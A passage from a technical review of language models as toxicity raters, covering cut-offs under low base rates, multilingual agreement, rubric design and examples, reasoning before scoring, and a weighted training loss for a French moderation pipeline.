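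None of these three studies measured toxicity. Repeated toxicity labels can be much steadier, as Haiku 5.5's were in the study by Yue and Vance. A binary label also needs only one cut-off, so gaps in the scale do little harm unless the cut-off a moderator wants falls inside one.

### When toxic comments are rare

In the test by Kumar and colleagues, GPT-4 with a cut-off of 5 caught 78% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 32% of the harmless ones. Its precision was 0.71, but half of the comments in the test were toxic, and few forums have such a high proportion.

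Suppose a forum has 10,000 comments, 5% of them toxic, and GPT-4 makes mistakes at the same rates. It catches 78% of the 500 toxic comments, or 390. It also flags 32% of the 9,500 harmless ones, or 3,040. Precision is 390 / 3,430, or about 11%, so roughly eight of every nine flags are wrong.

The table repeats the calculation for other cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Recall | Precision, half toxic | Precision, 5% toxic | F1, half toxic | F1, 5% toxic |
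|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.11 | **0.75** | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.42 | **0.33** |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

The cut-off with the highest F1 moves from 5 to 9, though the model and its scores are the same. Even at 9, GPT-4 would miss almost three quarters of the toxic comments, and most of the comments it flagged would not be toxic.

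When toxic comments are rare, any rater with the same error rates would lose as much precision, whether or not it gives scores. On the French benchmark of Delaval and colleagues, GPT-4o answered only "toxic" or "non-toxic". It caught 99% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 30% of the harmless ones, for a precision of 0.77. Half of the benchmark is toxic, but less than 5% of the full dataset is. At a base rate of 5%, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.15.

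The Reddit test is a check on this kind of arithmetic. GPT-3.5's precision fell from 83% on balanced data to 6.2% on live comments. The balanced results imply that it wrongly flagged about 9% of the comments that moderators had kept. Moderators removed only about 2% of live comments, and that lower base rate alone would have reduced precision to about 9%. The rest of the fall came from a drop in recall, from 43% to 29%, on the live comments.

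The arithmetic can also be too pessimistic, because harmless comments on a real forum may be easier to recognise than those in a benchmark. In the French project, GPT-4o-mini and the cut-off of 3 together cleared about 90% of the comments, and a person labelled the rest. Every toxic label came from that remaining tenth, and toxic comments make up 4 to 5% of the dataset, so roughly 40 to 50% of the comments the person labelled were toxic, well above 15%. The project used a different model and a much longer prompt than the GPT-4o test, which may also explain part of the difference.

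The base rate depends on how researchers treat human votes. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied ratings from Civil Comments, where raters had to choose one answer even if more than one seemed reasonable. They estimated how common toxicity would be under different assumptions about this ambiguity. At a cut-off of 0.5, raising their measure of the ambiguity from 0 to 0.05 doubled the estimated share of toxic texts. A cut-off chosen to make the flag rate match the base rate would have to change with that estimate.

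### Agreement with people in 28 languages

Two raters can agree on which side of a cut-off a text falls and still give it quite different scores. In *RTP-LX*, De Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2025) compared the scores themselves in 28 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Kiswahili and Thai. They started with 1,000 English prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentences from Reddit. Professional translators adapted the prompts to each culture instead of translating them word for word.

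For the other languages, the team also collected 50 to 100 prompts that contained no swearing, were hard to translate into English and could lead to a reply that offends native speakers. A question about a monarch's role, for example, looks innocent in English but is highly sensitive in Thailand.

Three people per language rated each text's toxicity from 1 to 5. They also rated seven narrower harms, such as insults, violence and microaggressions (subtle slights against a group), from 1 to 3. In May 2024, ten language models rated the same texts, using a prompt with the annotators' rubric plus examples.

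Many of the models did acceptably by the simplest measure, the share of scores that exactly matched the human label. Llama Guard matched most often, followed by Gemma 7B and GPT-4 Turbo. But most of the prompts were harmful, so a model could match many labels by giving nearly the same score every time.

De Wynter and colleagues therefore also used weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that treats a large gap between two scores as a worse disagreement than a small one. Pairs of human raters averaged 0.62. GPT-4 Turbo came closest, at about 0.40, and Gemma 2B was furthest, at about 0.08. Llama Guard fell from first place to second last. The true gap between the models and humans may be wider, because the models were compared with the majority of the human raters, which is usually easier to match than one person.

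The models tended to give higher scores than people did, and they often skipped the middle score on the three-point scales. The translators had also written harmless completions for the prompts. Gemma 2B wrongly scored up to 40% of these above the minimum, while Llama Guard made almost no such mistakes. All the models had trouble with microaggressions, bias and attacks on identity. Agreement was up to about 10% lower in languages with less text online.

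These results count against treating a model's 4 as equal to a human 4. They are weaker evidence against using a cut-off, which de Wynter and colleagues did not test. A higher cut-off corrects for a model that scores everything one point too high, but no cut-off can separate a microaggression from a friendly remark if the model gives both a 1. Seven of the ten models were also small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and all ten are now old.

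### The length of the scale and the wording of the prompt

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the range of a scale affects how closely models' ratings match people's. Twelve graduate students and six language models rated 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items included 25 from each of six benchmarks, one of which was ToxiGen, a set of machine-written texts for detecting toxic and implicitly hateful language. Both the students and the models could give fractional scores, so the scales differed in range but not in how finely a rater could score.

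The study used the intraclass correlation to compare the average human score with the average model score for each item. This measure equals 1 when the scores are identical and, unlike Pearson's correlation, falls if one side always scores higher than the other.

| Scale | Agreement on all 150 items | Agreement on the 25 toxicity items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.862 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.832 |
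| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.834 |

The 0-to-5 scale did best in both columns, but a lead of 0.03 on 25 texts is too small to decide which scale to use for toxicity. The low overall result for the 0-to-10 scale may also be due more to the human raters than to the models. Agreement among the six male raters fell from 0.904 on the 0-to-5 scale to 0.836 on the 0-to-10 scale, while agreement among the models rose slightly.

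Changing the scale also had little effect on the models' own toxicity scores. After Li, Zhao and colleagues converted the scores to a common range, each model's ratings of the same ToxiGen text on different scales agreed at about 0.95 on average. The figure was 0.74 on MT-Bench, where models judge open-ended chatbot answers. However, the high human-model agreement in the table comes from averaging six models. On all 150 items with the 0-to-5 scale, individual agreement with human ratings was 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for Mistral 7B.

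The range can matter more for other tasks. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) changed only the numbers on the scale and converted the results to a common range. Compared with the results on a five-point scale, 14.2% of the scores moved by more than 10 points out of 100, and 5.7% by more than 20. The tasks included mathematics, coding and following instructions, so these figures may not apply to toxicity. They are still a good reason to choose a new cut-off after any change of scale, instead of converting a 3 out of 5 into a 6 out of 10.

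Changing the wording can change the labels even when the scale stays the same. In one paraphrase, Koh and colleagues replaced "unethical, rude, biased, and anti-social" with "unprincipled, unpleasant, prejudiced, and distasteful" and made a few similar changes. GPT-4 then missed at least 19 more of the 250 toxic remarks from Prosocial Dialogue, an increase of 7.6 to 8.8 percentage points depending on the temperature.

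The same change made GPT-4 better at recognising harmless remarks, by 3.2 to 4.8 points, so average accuracy across the two groups fell by only two or three points. Most of the effect looks like that of a higher cut-off, which reduces both correct and mistaken flags. On ParaDetox, the paraphrase instead led GPT-4 to catch slightly more toxic texts and clear slightly fewer harmless ones. A user could not have corrected for the effect on both datasets by moving the cut-off in one direction.

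### Bad ranking or a badly placed cut-off

A cut-off can produce mistakes because it is in the wrong place or because the scores put texts in the wrong order. The table uses the results of Kumar and colleagues to roughly separate these two causes. It compares each model's mistakes on the 10,000 comments at a shared cut-off of 5 with its mistakes at its own best cut-off.

| Model | Mistakes at a cut-off of 5 | Best cut-off | Mistakes at the best cut-off |
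|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2,800 | 7 | 2,600 |
| GPT-4 | 2,700 | 7 | 2,600 |
| Gemini Pro | 3,600 | 9 | 2,900 |

Choosing the best cut-off removes less than a tenth of the mistakes for the two OpenAI models and about a fifth for Gemini Pro. The rest come from how the models rank the comments or from wrong human labels. The areas under the ROC curve support this, since they show that these models rank a random toxic comment and a random harmless one in the wrong order about a fifth of the time, counting a tie as half a mistake.

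The cut-off matters more when toxic comments are rare. In the study by Yue and Vance, when Haiku 5.5 flagged only as many comments as the crowd had, 36% of its flags were right, compared with about 22% when it used the named levels (a figure implied by its flag rate and kappa). But its recall fell from about two thirds to 36%, and it still agreed with the crowd much less than a single crowd rater did. At the crowd's flag rate, all seven language models in the study still flagged harmless comments with several uses of "you" far more often than those with none, which is a fault in how they rank comments.

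On this evidence, poor ranking hurts accuracy more than a badly placed cut-off does, but the cut-off is the main reason the number of flags varies so much between models, prompts and forums. Poor ranking is no reason to prefer yes-or-no answers, since a model that mistakes a friendly "you" for an attack can do so in either format. The objection to scores is strongest when someone takes a cut-off from a paper or an older model and applies it without checking it.

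Checking a cut-off takes a fair amount of human labelling. On a forum where 5% of comments are toxic, a random sample of 500 would contain only about 25 toxic ones. If a model caught 78% of them, its true recall could be 16 points higher or lower. The forum would need a larger sample to choose a cut-off with confidence, and would have to check again whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

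## The case for defining each level with examples

When a prompt gives only a scale from 1 to 10, the meaning of a 4 or a 7 varies between models, which is why Gemini Pro produced twice as many false alarms as GPT-4 at the same cut-off. A rubric fixes the meanings in advance. If 4 stands for pointed mockery and 6 for open humiliation, the model can compare a comment with each description and give the number of the closest match. Delaval and colleagues justify their own rubric this way, arguing that language models are often poor at giving precise absolute scores but do well when they can compare texts and reason within defined levels.

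Defined levels also let people discuss what a cut-off means. A forum can decide to remove pointed mockery and everything worse, instead of finding by trial and error which scores match its rules. Human raters can label a sample with the same rubric. If the model keeps misplacing one kind of comment, someone can rewrite the definition causing the error.

In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish rubrics that lead to one overall judgement from those that score several qualities separately and from checklists of yes-or-no questions. A toxicity scale with described levels is the first kind. Much of the research tests checklists, so its results apply to toxicity scales only indirectly.

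### The French rubric, level by level

The rubric that Delaval and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini has eleven levels, each with a short description and an example.

| Score | What the level covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neutral, informative or kind, with no judgement or offensive hint | "I hate sci-fi" |
| 1 | A light or familiar tone, harmless humour, gentle irony | "What a klutz" |
| 2 | Mild vulgarity, or a harmless stereotype with little hostility | "Boomers don't understand TikTok" |
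| 3 | An ambiguous tone, with an implied stereotype that could offend but no clear attack | "Parisians, always complaining" |
| 4 | Pointed mockery, condescension or cultural bias that could hurt | Praise for speaking well "for an Arab guy" |
| 5 | A stigmatising prejudice or a morally controversial remark | A dismissive remark about transgender people |
| 6 | Degrading or humiliating remarks, or an intention to harm | A crude personal insult |
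| 7 | Strong verbal violence, such as threats or degrading sexual remarks | A claim that being transgender is a mental illness |
| 8 | Hate speech, clearly toxic aggression, or making light of grave subjects | A slogan hostile to the police |
| 9 | Calls for violence or suicide, or open harassment | Severe abuse of one person |
| 10 | Illegal or morally reprehensible content, with approval | A boast about a serious crime |

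The examples show the model how to interpret the level descriptions. Read literally, the description of level 0 excludes any judgement, but its example is a strong opinion about science fiction. From this example, the model can infer that only judgements about people count.

An example can also conflict with its level's description. Level 7 covers threats and degrading sexual remarks, but its example is a claim that being transgender is an illness, which better fits level 5's description, stigmatising prejudice. A model would score such a comment 5 if it followed the descriptions and 7 if it followed the examples.

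The rubric narrows the choice of level but doesn't settle it for a borderline case such as the invented comment "You're surprisingly polite for a Parisian." Level 3 fits because the comment relies on a stereotype about Parisians without clearly attacking anyone, and the example for that level mocks the same group. Level 4 also fits because the comment is condescending and, like the example for that level, is a backhanded compliment. Level 5 does not fit because a joke about Parisians hardly stigmatises them. If the comment named an immigrant group instead, level 5 would become plausible, though the sentence would still have the form of the level 4 example.

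The rubric has narrowed eleven scores to two, but the choice still matters because the French project's cut-off falls between them.

Delaval and colleagues write that the rubric ensures highly consistent scores. They checked more than 500 of the model's explanations and found them generally coherent. But they publish no comparison with a scale whose levels are undefined, so the consistency they saw could come from the rubric, the reasoning that precedes the score, or the model itself.

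Some of their published outputs depart from the rubric. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on GPT-4o-mini's annotations and tested it on other languages. It gave a 4 to a Spanish comment that used a swear word to complain about recycling an old microwave, although the comment mocks nobody and the rubric puts mild vulgarity at level 2. It gave a French comment a 3 while describing its tone as neutral and free of judgement, which is almost the wording of level 0. These are only two examples, and they come from Qwen3-4B, so they don't show how often GPT-4o-mini made such mistakes.

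### Adding definitions, levels and examples in steps

*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests more closely what each part of a rubric contributes, by building up a toxicity prompt in four steps. The test used 120 online comments, each rated by about 54 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people. The models estimated what percentage of a group would call a comment toxic or very toxic, without seeing any of those ratings.

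The first prompt contained only the question. The second added definitions of five kinds of toxicity: obscenity, negativity about identity, insults, threats and personal attacks. The third added descriptions of five levels from "very toxic" to "very healthy", based on how likely a comment is to make someone leave or continue a discussion. The fourth added three example comments with the true percentages.

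| Step | Effect on error in predicting women's ratings |
|---|---|
| Add definitions of the kinds of toxicity | Generally lower for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open models |
| Add descriptions of the levels | Generally lower again for GPT-OSS |
| Add three examples | Higher for GPT-5.1, a larger OpenAI model from 2025 |

The larger GPT-OSS model had a lower error with all three additions than with the question alone. But Amin and colleagues warn that more structure is not always better, since the same addition can help one model and harm another.

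They also separated two sources of error:

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a model's average estimate is from the truth, and variance is how much its estimates differ from one run to the next. Suppose 60% of women find a comment toxic, and a model estimates 70% in one run and 80% in another. Its average is 75%, so its bias is 15 points and its squared bias is 225. Each estimate is 5 points from that average, so the variance is 25. The mean squared error is the sum of the squared bias and the variance, which is 250.

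The fuller prompts reduced every model's variance, but it was already small. Most of the reduction in error came from lower bias, as the added text moved the estimates up or down together, sometimes past the right answer. Such a shift acts much like a change of cut-off, and isn't evidence that the model has become better at telling a worse comment from a milder one.

The human raters had read the same five level descriptions, so the models had the definition of "toxic" used by the people whose answers they were predicting. A rubric written later for other data can't provide that. The models also estimated percentages instead of assigning levels, so the experiment supports scales like the French one only indirectly.

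GPT-5.1 may have done worse with examples because of which ones were chosen. Amin and colleagues suggest that they can act as anchors, pulling the model's estimates towards the examples' values. In the prompt about women's ratings, the examples had true percentages of 2%, 81% and 98%, so none showed a comment on which women were evenly divided.

Delaval and colleagues also tested definitions and examples with yes-or-no answers instead of their 0-to-10 scale. They ran two models on 1,388 French comments, half of them toxic. The shares below of comments caught and wrongly flagged are calculated from their published recall figures.

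| Prompt | Qwen3-4B: toxic caught | Qwen3-4B: harmless flagged | Qwen3-4B: accuracy | DeepSeek-V3: toxic caught | DeepSeek-V3: harmless flagged | DeepSeek-V3: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short definition | 63% | 10% | 76.5% | 98% | 31% | 83.6% |
| Detailed definition | 66% | 11% | 77.2% | 99% | 32% | 83.6% |
| Plus one toxic example | 82% | 20% | 80.8% | 97% | 29% | 84.1% |
| Plus one harmless example | 83% | 21% | 81.0% | 98% | 29% | 84.7% |
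| Plus four examples | 90% | 32% | 79.1% | 97% | 26% | 85.4% |
| Plus ten examples | 86% | 24% | 80.6% | 98% | 26% | 85.7% |

The longer definition made almost no difference. A single example, whether toxic or harmless, sharply increased the number of comments Qwen3-4B flagged. Any example seems to have lowered the model's cut-off for labelling a comment toxic, and the model was evidently not copying the example's label.

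Examples raised accuracy only slightly, by at most 4.5 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and about 2 for DeepSeek-V3, but they brought the two models' cut-offs much closer together. With the short definition, Qwen3-4B flagged 36% of all comments and DeepSeek-V3 flagged 64%. With four examples both flagged 61%, and with ten they flagged 55% and 62%. Equal flag rates don't mean that the models flagged the same comments.

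### Who writes the rubric

A user who has no rubric can ask a language model to write one. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well that works. For each of 1,147 pairs of chatbot replies, a judge model had to pick the reply that people preferred. Annotators wrote a checklist of two to ten yes-or-no questions for each request, without seeing the replies. The judge used either no checklist, one written by a model, or the one written by the annotators.

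The results differ most on safety. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose correctly in 34% of the safety pairs with no checklist, 31% with its own and 95% with the human one. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reached 25% with its own and 91% with the human one. Other methods for generating checklists did somewhat better, up to 39%, but still below the 50% expected from guessing.

Scores below 50% are partly due to Zhang and colleagues keeping difficult pairs, including many in which the worse reply was longer, better formatted or more confident. The safety portion also has only about 80 pairs. But a difference of more than 60 points between two checklists, with the same judge and the same replies, is too large for the sample to explain.

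Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to criteria missing from the model-written checklists. Human checklists for safety requests stated when a reply should refuse, but the models often omitted such a rule. Across all subjects, the generated checklists recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, depending on the method. More than half of the models' criteria matched none of the human ones. Generating more checklists or revising them repeatedly did not close the gap.

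The human checklists may help not only because they are well written but also because they reflect the same kind of judgement as the human preferences that define a correct answer. That is a reason to use them if the aim is to reproduce human labels. The 95% therefore measures how well the judge applied a human standard, not whether the standard was right.

Model-written rubrics can work when people supply the standard. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested judges that assess whether chatbot replies to harmful requests are safe. They collected public safety guidelines from several countries, turned them into 84 categories of harm, and had experts review the policy for each. A language model then used the relevant policy to write a rubric for each request, listing specific harms and exemptions such as factual discussion or a clear refusal.

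Using these rubrics, the model Hy3 agreed with the human label on 95.3% of 236 replies. It agreed on 87.3% with a general safety prompt and on 86.9% with only the category's written policy. The policy did better than the general prompt only after a model had turned it into criteria for the specific request.

Hy3 also wrote the rubrics, but two other judge models did better with them too. The judges agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86. A forum's nearest equivalent would be a policy that people have agreed on, with criteria for each kind of comment the forum receives. Li, Huang and colleagues did not test forum comments, and a reply to a known harmful request may be easier to check than an insult that depends on tone.

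### Agreeing on how serious something is

Models rating on a severity scale may disagree about the level even when they agree that something is wrong. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a study of AI tools that write up medical consultations. They needed to grade how much it would matter if a note left out a fact, using three levels: critical, supporting and peripheral.

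Without a written rubric, two leading models agreed barely better than chance (kappa 0.18) when grading the same facts. With a rubric, two models reached a kappa of 0.66. The models and most of the facts also differed between the two tests. The pair without the rubric were successive generations from one company and graded 171 facts, while the pair with it came from different companies and graded 683. Models from the same family would normally be expected to agree more, so the choice of models probably doesn't explain the improvement, but the choice of facts might.

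Both models that used the rubric also graded more severely than models without it. Within a single model family, agreement between grades with and without the rubric was only 0.39. If a toxicity rubric had the same effect, a forum that added one and kept its old cut-off would remove more comments, even if its users and rules stayed the same.

Two clinicians later applied the rubric to other findings. They matched the existing grades exactly in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one level away. That is encouraging, but the scale has only three levels, so grades can't differ by more than two. One clinician also tended to grade more severely and the other more leniently, so their grades don't show whether the rubric is too severe.

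Severity may also need a different description for each subject. A threat can become worse by being more specific and a stereotype by being more contemptuous, but a single scale has to rank both. Yin, Laban and colleagues wrote separate severity rubrics for 11 harmful topics for *BingoGuard*, a moderation system presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They had found that existing moderation models could recognise harmful replies but struggled to judge how harmful they were, and could miss the milder ones.

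Few datasets had severity labels, so Yin and colleagues generated replies at different levels of severity and filtered out the poor ones. They used the resulting 54,897 examples to train an 8-billion-parameter model to give both a safety label and a severity level. The model beat WildGuard, the best earlier public model, by 4.3%. They report that training on severity levels also made the model better at detecting harmful replies.

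BingoGuard is trained on thousands of examples of its severity levels, whereas a prompt might give one per level. Its success supports using defined severity levels in training, but doesn't show that putting the same definitions in a prompt would have a similar effect.

### Overlapping levels, rigid wording and misleading examples

Levels 2 to 5 of the French rubric all cover some form of group stereotype or bias. Level 2 includes a harmless stereotype, level 3 an implied one, level 4 cultural bias and level 5 stigmatising prejudice. To choose between them, the model has to judge how much a remark hurts, which the rubric was supposed to help it do. Fewer levels would mean fewer such boundaries, and when Li, Zhao and colleagues compared scales on toxicity, the 0-to-5 scale did slightly better than longer ones.

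Overlap matters less to someone who needs only a binary label. Confusing a 7 with an 8 changes nothing if the cut-off is 4, so the effort should go into the wording and examples on either side of the cut-off. A rule for ties also helps. Fox and colleagues used the lower grade whenever their two models disagreed. This made the result predictable, but a forum that did the same would miss more insults.

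Absolute wording causes a different kind of mistake. Zhang and colleagues rated how strict and how necessary each checklist question was. They gave the highest strictness rating to 12.8% of the questions written by models and 7.7% of those written by people. Models also wrote strict but unnecessary questions more often than people did. In one case, a user asked for a program to convert every database query from one format to another. The human checklist required the reply to admit that this was unrealistic, while the model's checklist required complete coverage. The judge therefore rejected an honest partial solution and accepted a reply that falsely claimed to handle everything.

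A toxicity rubric that treats every slur as severe would lead to a similar mistake on a comment that quotes a slur to condemn it. Rubrics usually address this with exemptions, and those of Li, Huang and colleagues attach them to each harm. General exemptions may not be enough, though. The detailed French definition adds that a vulgar or mildly mocking message can be harmless, depending on its intention and intensity. With that definition, both models wrongly flagged slightly more harmless comments than with the short one. The same prompt also states that a comment can be toxic without any insult, which may have cancelled out the exemption.

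Examples can mislead a model by contradicting a description or by pulling scores towards themselves, as the French rubric and GPT-5.1 illustrate. Choosing several examples for each level, including some near its edges, should make it harder for a model to fix on one feature, such as a mention of Parisians, but no study here tested this on a toxicity scale. Anyone who adds examples can check their effect by scoring the same human-labelled comments with and without them, as long as none of the examples is among those comments.

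A model can misapply even a good rubric. Given checklists written by humans, the best judges in RubricBench were right about 85% of the time overall. Some noticed that a reply had failed an essential requirement but chose it anyway because it explained things better. Others counted how many requirements each reply had met, as though all of them mattered equally.

### Criteria that affect one another

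Moderators often want several judgements at once, such as whether a comment is an insult, a threat or an attack on someone's identity. Putting all these questions in one prompt is cheaper, but the answers can then influence one another. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured this effect by asking models about each criterion separately and then all together.

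On medical conversations with up to ten yes-or-no criteria each, the open model Qwen3-32B gave the same answer both ways for 89% of the criteria, but all the answers matched for only 36% of the conversations. On general chatbot replies scored from 1 to 5 on three criteria, 70% of individual scores matched, and all three scores matched for 41% of replies. Changing only the order of the criteria could reverse an answer.

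Random variation doesn't explain these differences, since every model gave the same answer at least 98% of the time when the same prompt was repeated.

Asking about each criterion separately avoids the interference but requires more calls to the model. The paper's alternative is to train a model so that its answers to the combined prompt match its own separate answers. For Qwen3-32B, this training raised the share of replies with three identical scores from 41% to 59%, but did not improve results on the medical conversations. The training also uses the separate answers as its target, so any mistakes in them remain.

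This problem is largely absent when the model rates only toxicity, on a single scale. The problem could arise if a forum added separate scales for insults and threats to the same prompt but kept its old toxicity cut-off.

### More agreement among models than with people

Models that read the same level descriptions may agree because they share an understanding of the levels or because they make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared these two kinds of agreement on seven sets of texts, including essays by English learners, conversations and chatbot replies. Three recent low-cost language models and Jev, a classifier-like model that chooses between written options, rated the texts using identical descriptions and no examples. The paper reports agreement as weighted kappas.

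| Texts | Models with one another | Models with human labels | One human rater with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single turns in conversations | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole conversations | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Chatbot replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | not available |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies about news and facts | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
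| Replies in assigned characters | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

On every set, the models agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Part of the difference may come from noise in the labels, since human raters also disagreed with each other. On four of the six sets with several raters, the models matched the labels at least as well as one human rater matched the others.

The models all scored the essays lower than the human raters did, and this gap is harder to dismiss. Human raters put 36% of their scores in the top two of five levels, while no model put more than about 4% there. On six of the seven sets, all four models gave lower average scores than the human raters.

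Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions missing from the descriptions. They also suspect that some wording discourages high scores, such as describing writing at the top grammar level as native-like. They propose adding example essays for each level and replacing that phrase with features a reader can observe, but have not yet tested these changes. Perplexity's Decider, a second classifier-like model, came close to human accuracy on the essays with the same descriptions, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

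These studies give stronger evidence that rubrics make models consistent with one another than that rubrics make them correct. Agreement on severity rose sharply in the clinical study, and examples brought two very different French raters to similar flag rates. Correctness improved most when the rubric included the standard behind the human labels, as with the checklists that people wrote for RubricBench and the policies that experts reviewed for Li, Huang and colleagues. A rubric that omits part of that standard can lead several models to the same wrong score. Whether the French rubric makes toxicity scores more correct remains untested. To test this, the same model could score the same human-labelled comments with and without the level descriptions. Each version would need its own cut-off, so that a mere shift in the scores would not count as an improvement.

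## The case for letting reasoning and score decide together

In the French project, Delaval and colleagues have the model finish a written analysis, which includes the rubric score, before it answers yes or no. A single number leaves out details a moderator would want to know, such as whether a comment attacks anyone and whether the writer agrees with the words they quote. The analysis can record these details, and the model can use them in its final answer.

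### From a comment to a verdict

GPT-4o-mini writes the analysis in steps, and at each step it receives new instructions along with what it has already written. The last column of the table shows an invented analysis of the remark about the polite Parisian.

| Step | What the model writes | "You're surprisingly polite for a Parisian" |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | The subject, a summary and the probable meaning | The writer praises someone's manners and implies that Parisians are usually rude |
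| Tone and intent | One or more tones, each with a degree of certainty | Condescending (high), joking (moderate) |
| Implicit toxicity | Any indirect way the comment conveys hostility | A microaggression |
| Score | A number from 0 to 10, with a justification | 4, because the compliment could hurt |
| Verdict | Yes or no | No |

A backhanded compliment to an Arab man, the rubric's example for level 4, could get the same score but the answer "yes". The analysis, unlike the score, would record which group each comment targets.

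For the third step, Delaval and colleagues define 15 categories. Several cover disguised hostility, such as coded language, hateful ideas in polite wording, or jokes with a hateful message. Others cover comments that contain toxic words for a harmless reason, such as quoting a statement without endorsing it or openly criticising it. A model that recognises such a quotation can answer no even if the words would score highly.

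Each step builds on the earlier ones, so an early misreading can affect the rest. On some French forums, "Swedes" is sarcastic code for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. GPT-4o-mini interpreted a comment about teachers and Swedes as a simple price comparison. Delaval and colleagues added the step on implicit toxicity to reduce such errors, but a model that hasn't learned the code may still miss it at that step.

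Other research suggests this step is difficult. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on the toxic implications of social media comments, includes a close analysis of 47 cases. GPT-4o's structured description of the implication matched a human annotation in 23 of them, and in 14 it found no implication at all. In many of the other cases, its free-text description was right but it filled in the required fields incorrectly.

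### Why the score is only an auxiliary signal

Delaval and colleagues treat both the score and the earlier reasoning as potentially noisy, and expect the two together to be more reliable than either alone. Combining signals helps most when their mistakes are independent. If three signals are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time when all three always make the same mistakes.

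In the French pipeline, one model writes every step after reading its own earlier ones, so its mistakes across steps probably overlap a great deal. The analysis may still improve the verdict by helping the model notice something it would otherwise miss, but it is not the same as asking several independent raters.

### Two comments with a score of 4

The paper's appendix shows what Qwen3-4B, the small model trained on these analyses, wrote about comments in other languages. A German comment and a Spanish one both score 4 out of 10. The German comment uses a crude word for the reader's nastiness and compares it to the size of a public outcry. The Spanish one is the complaint about recycling an old microwave.

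The model answered that the German comment is toxic. The paper's heading presents the Spanish comment as non-toxic, but the printed output ends with the question of whether the message is toxic and gives no answer. An Italian example that scored 9 ends the same way, so the paper may have omitted the answers. The heading is therefore the only evidence that the model reached a different verdict on the Spanish comment.

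If the heading is right, no cut-off could reproduce the two labels, because a cut-off of 4 or lower would flag both comments and a higher one would flag neither.

There is a good reason to treat the two comments differently, since the German one insults a person and the Spanish one insults a chore. Delaval and colleagues draw this distinction when explaining why they disagree with some of the labels in RTP-LX, the multilingual dataset that both comments come from. They do not count swearing as toxic when it shows no intention to attack or harm a particular person.

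However, the printed analysis doesn't give that reason. It describes the German comment as frustration about the size of some event and never mentions an insult to the reader. The justifications for the two scores are also nearly the same. Both cite vulgarity and condescension and note the absence of serious hate or threats. If anything, the Spanish one is harsher, because it adds contempt. Someone who read only these passages could not tell which comment the model had called toxic. But the paper omits the middle of each output, where the model would have described the tone and any implicit toxicity.

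The two examples can't show whether the difference reflects judgement or inconsistency. One test would be to swap the targets, so that the German comment swears at a chore and the Spanish one at a person. If the verdicts depend on the target, they should swap too. Repeating the test with many pairs and several runs would show whether the pattern holds.

Another printed example is harder to defend. The French comment that scored 3 for its supposedly neutral tone lists three celebrities and refers to them as famous Arabs. The model had first described the tone as sarcastic, pejorative and provocative, with certainties of 80%, 70% and 60%. Its final answer was no, which agrees with the score but not with that description. Putting the description and the score in one analysis did not resolve the contradiction, but it did leave a record in which a reviewer could notice it.

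### Training the model to focus on its answer

Delaval and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write the whole analysis and then the verdict. Ordinary training raises the probability a model gives to each token of a target text, and every token counts equally. An analysis may contain hundreds of tokens and the verdict only one or two, so the verdict has little influence on what the model learns.

Their solution, which they call a dynamic weighted loss, changes how much each kind of token counts as training proceeds. The loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce:

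L(τ) = −E [ Σₜ α(cₜ, τ) × log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) ].

Here x is the input, including the comment, and yₜ is the t-th token of the target text. P is the probability the model assigns to that token given the input and the earlier tokens. The weight α depends on the training stage τ and on cₜ, which marks whether the token belongs to the reasoning or the answer. E is the average over the training examples.

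Both weights start at 1. After each epoch, or full pass through the training data, the method multiplies the answer's weight by a factor k and divides the reasoning's weight by k. Delaval and colleagues gave k = 5 as an example and trained for three epochs. The table applies these values to an invented analysis with 200 reasoning tokens and one answer token.

| Epoch | Weight of each reasoning token | Weight of the answer token | Answer's share of the total weight |
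|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 5 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 25 | 76% |

Training focuses first on the format of the analysis and then on getting the label right. The next table gives the results on the balanced set of 1,388 French comments. Each training stage after the first includes the ones above it.

| Stage | Accuracy | Toxic comments caught | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
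| No training, ten examples in the prompt | 0.806 | 86% | 24% |
| Ordinary training | 0.621 | 27% | 2% |
| Toxic comments oversampled | 0.823 | 72% | 7% |
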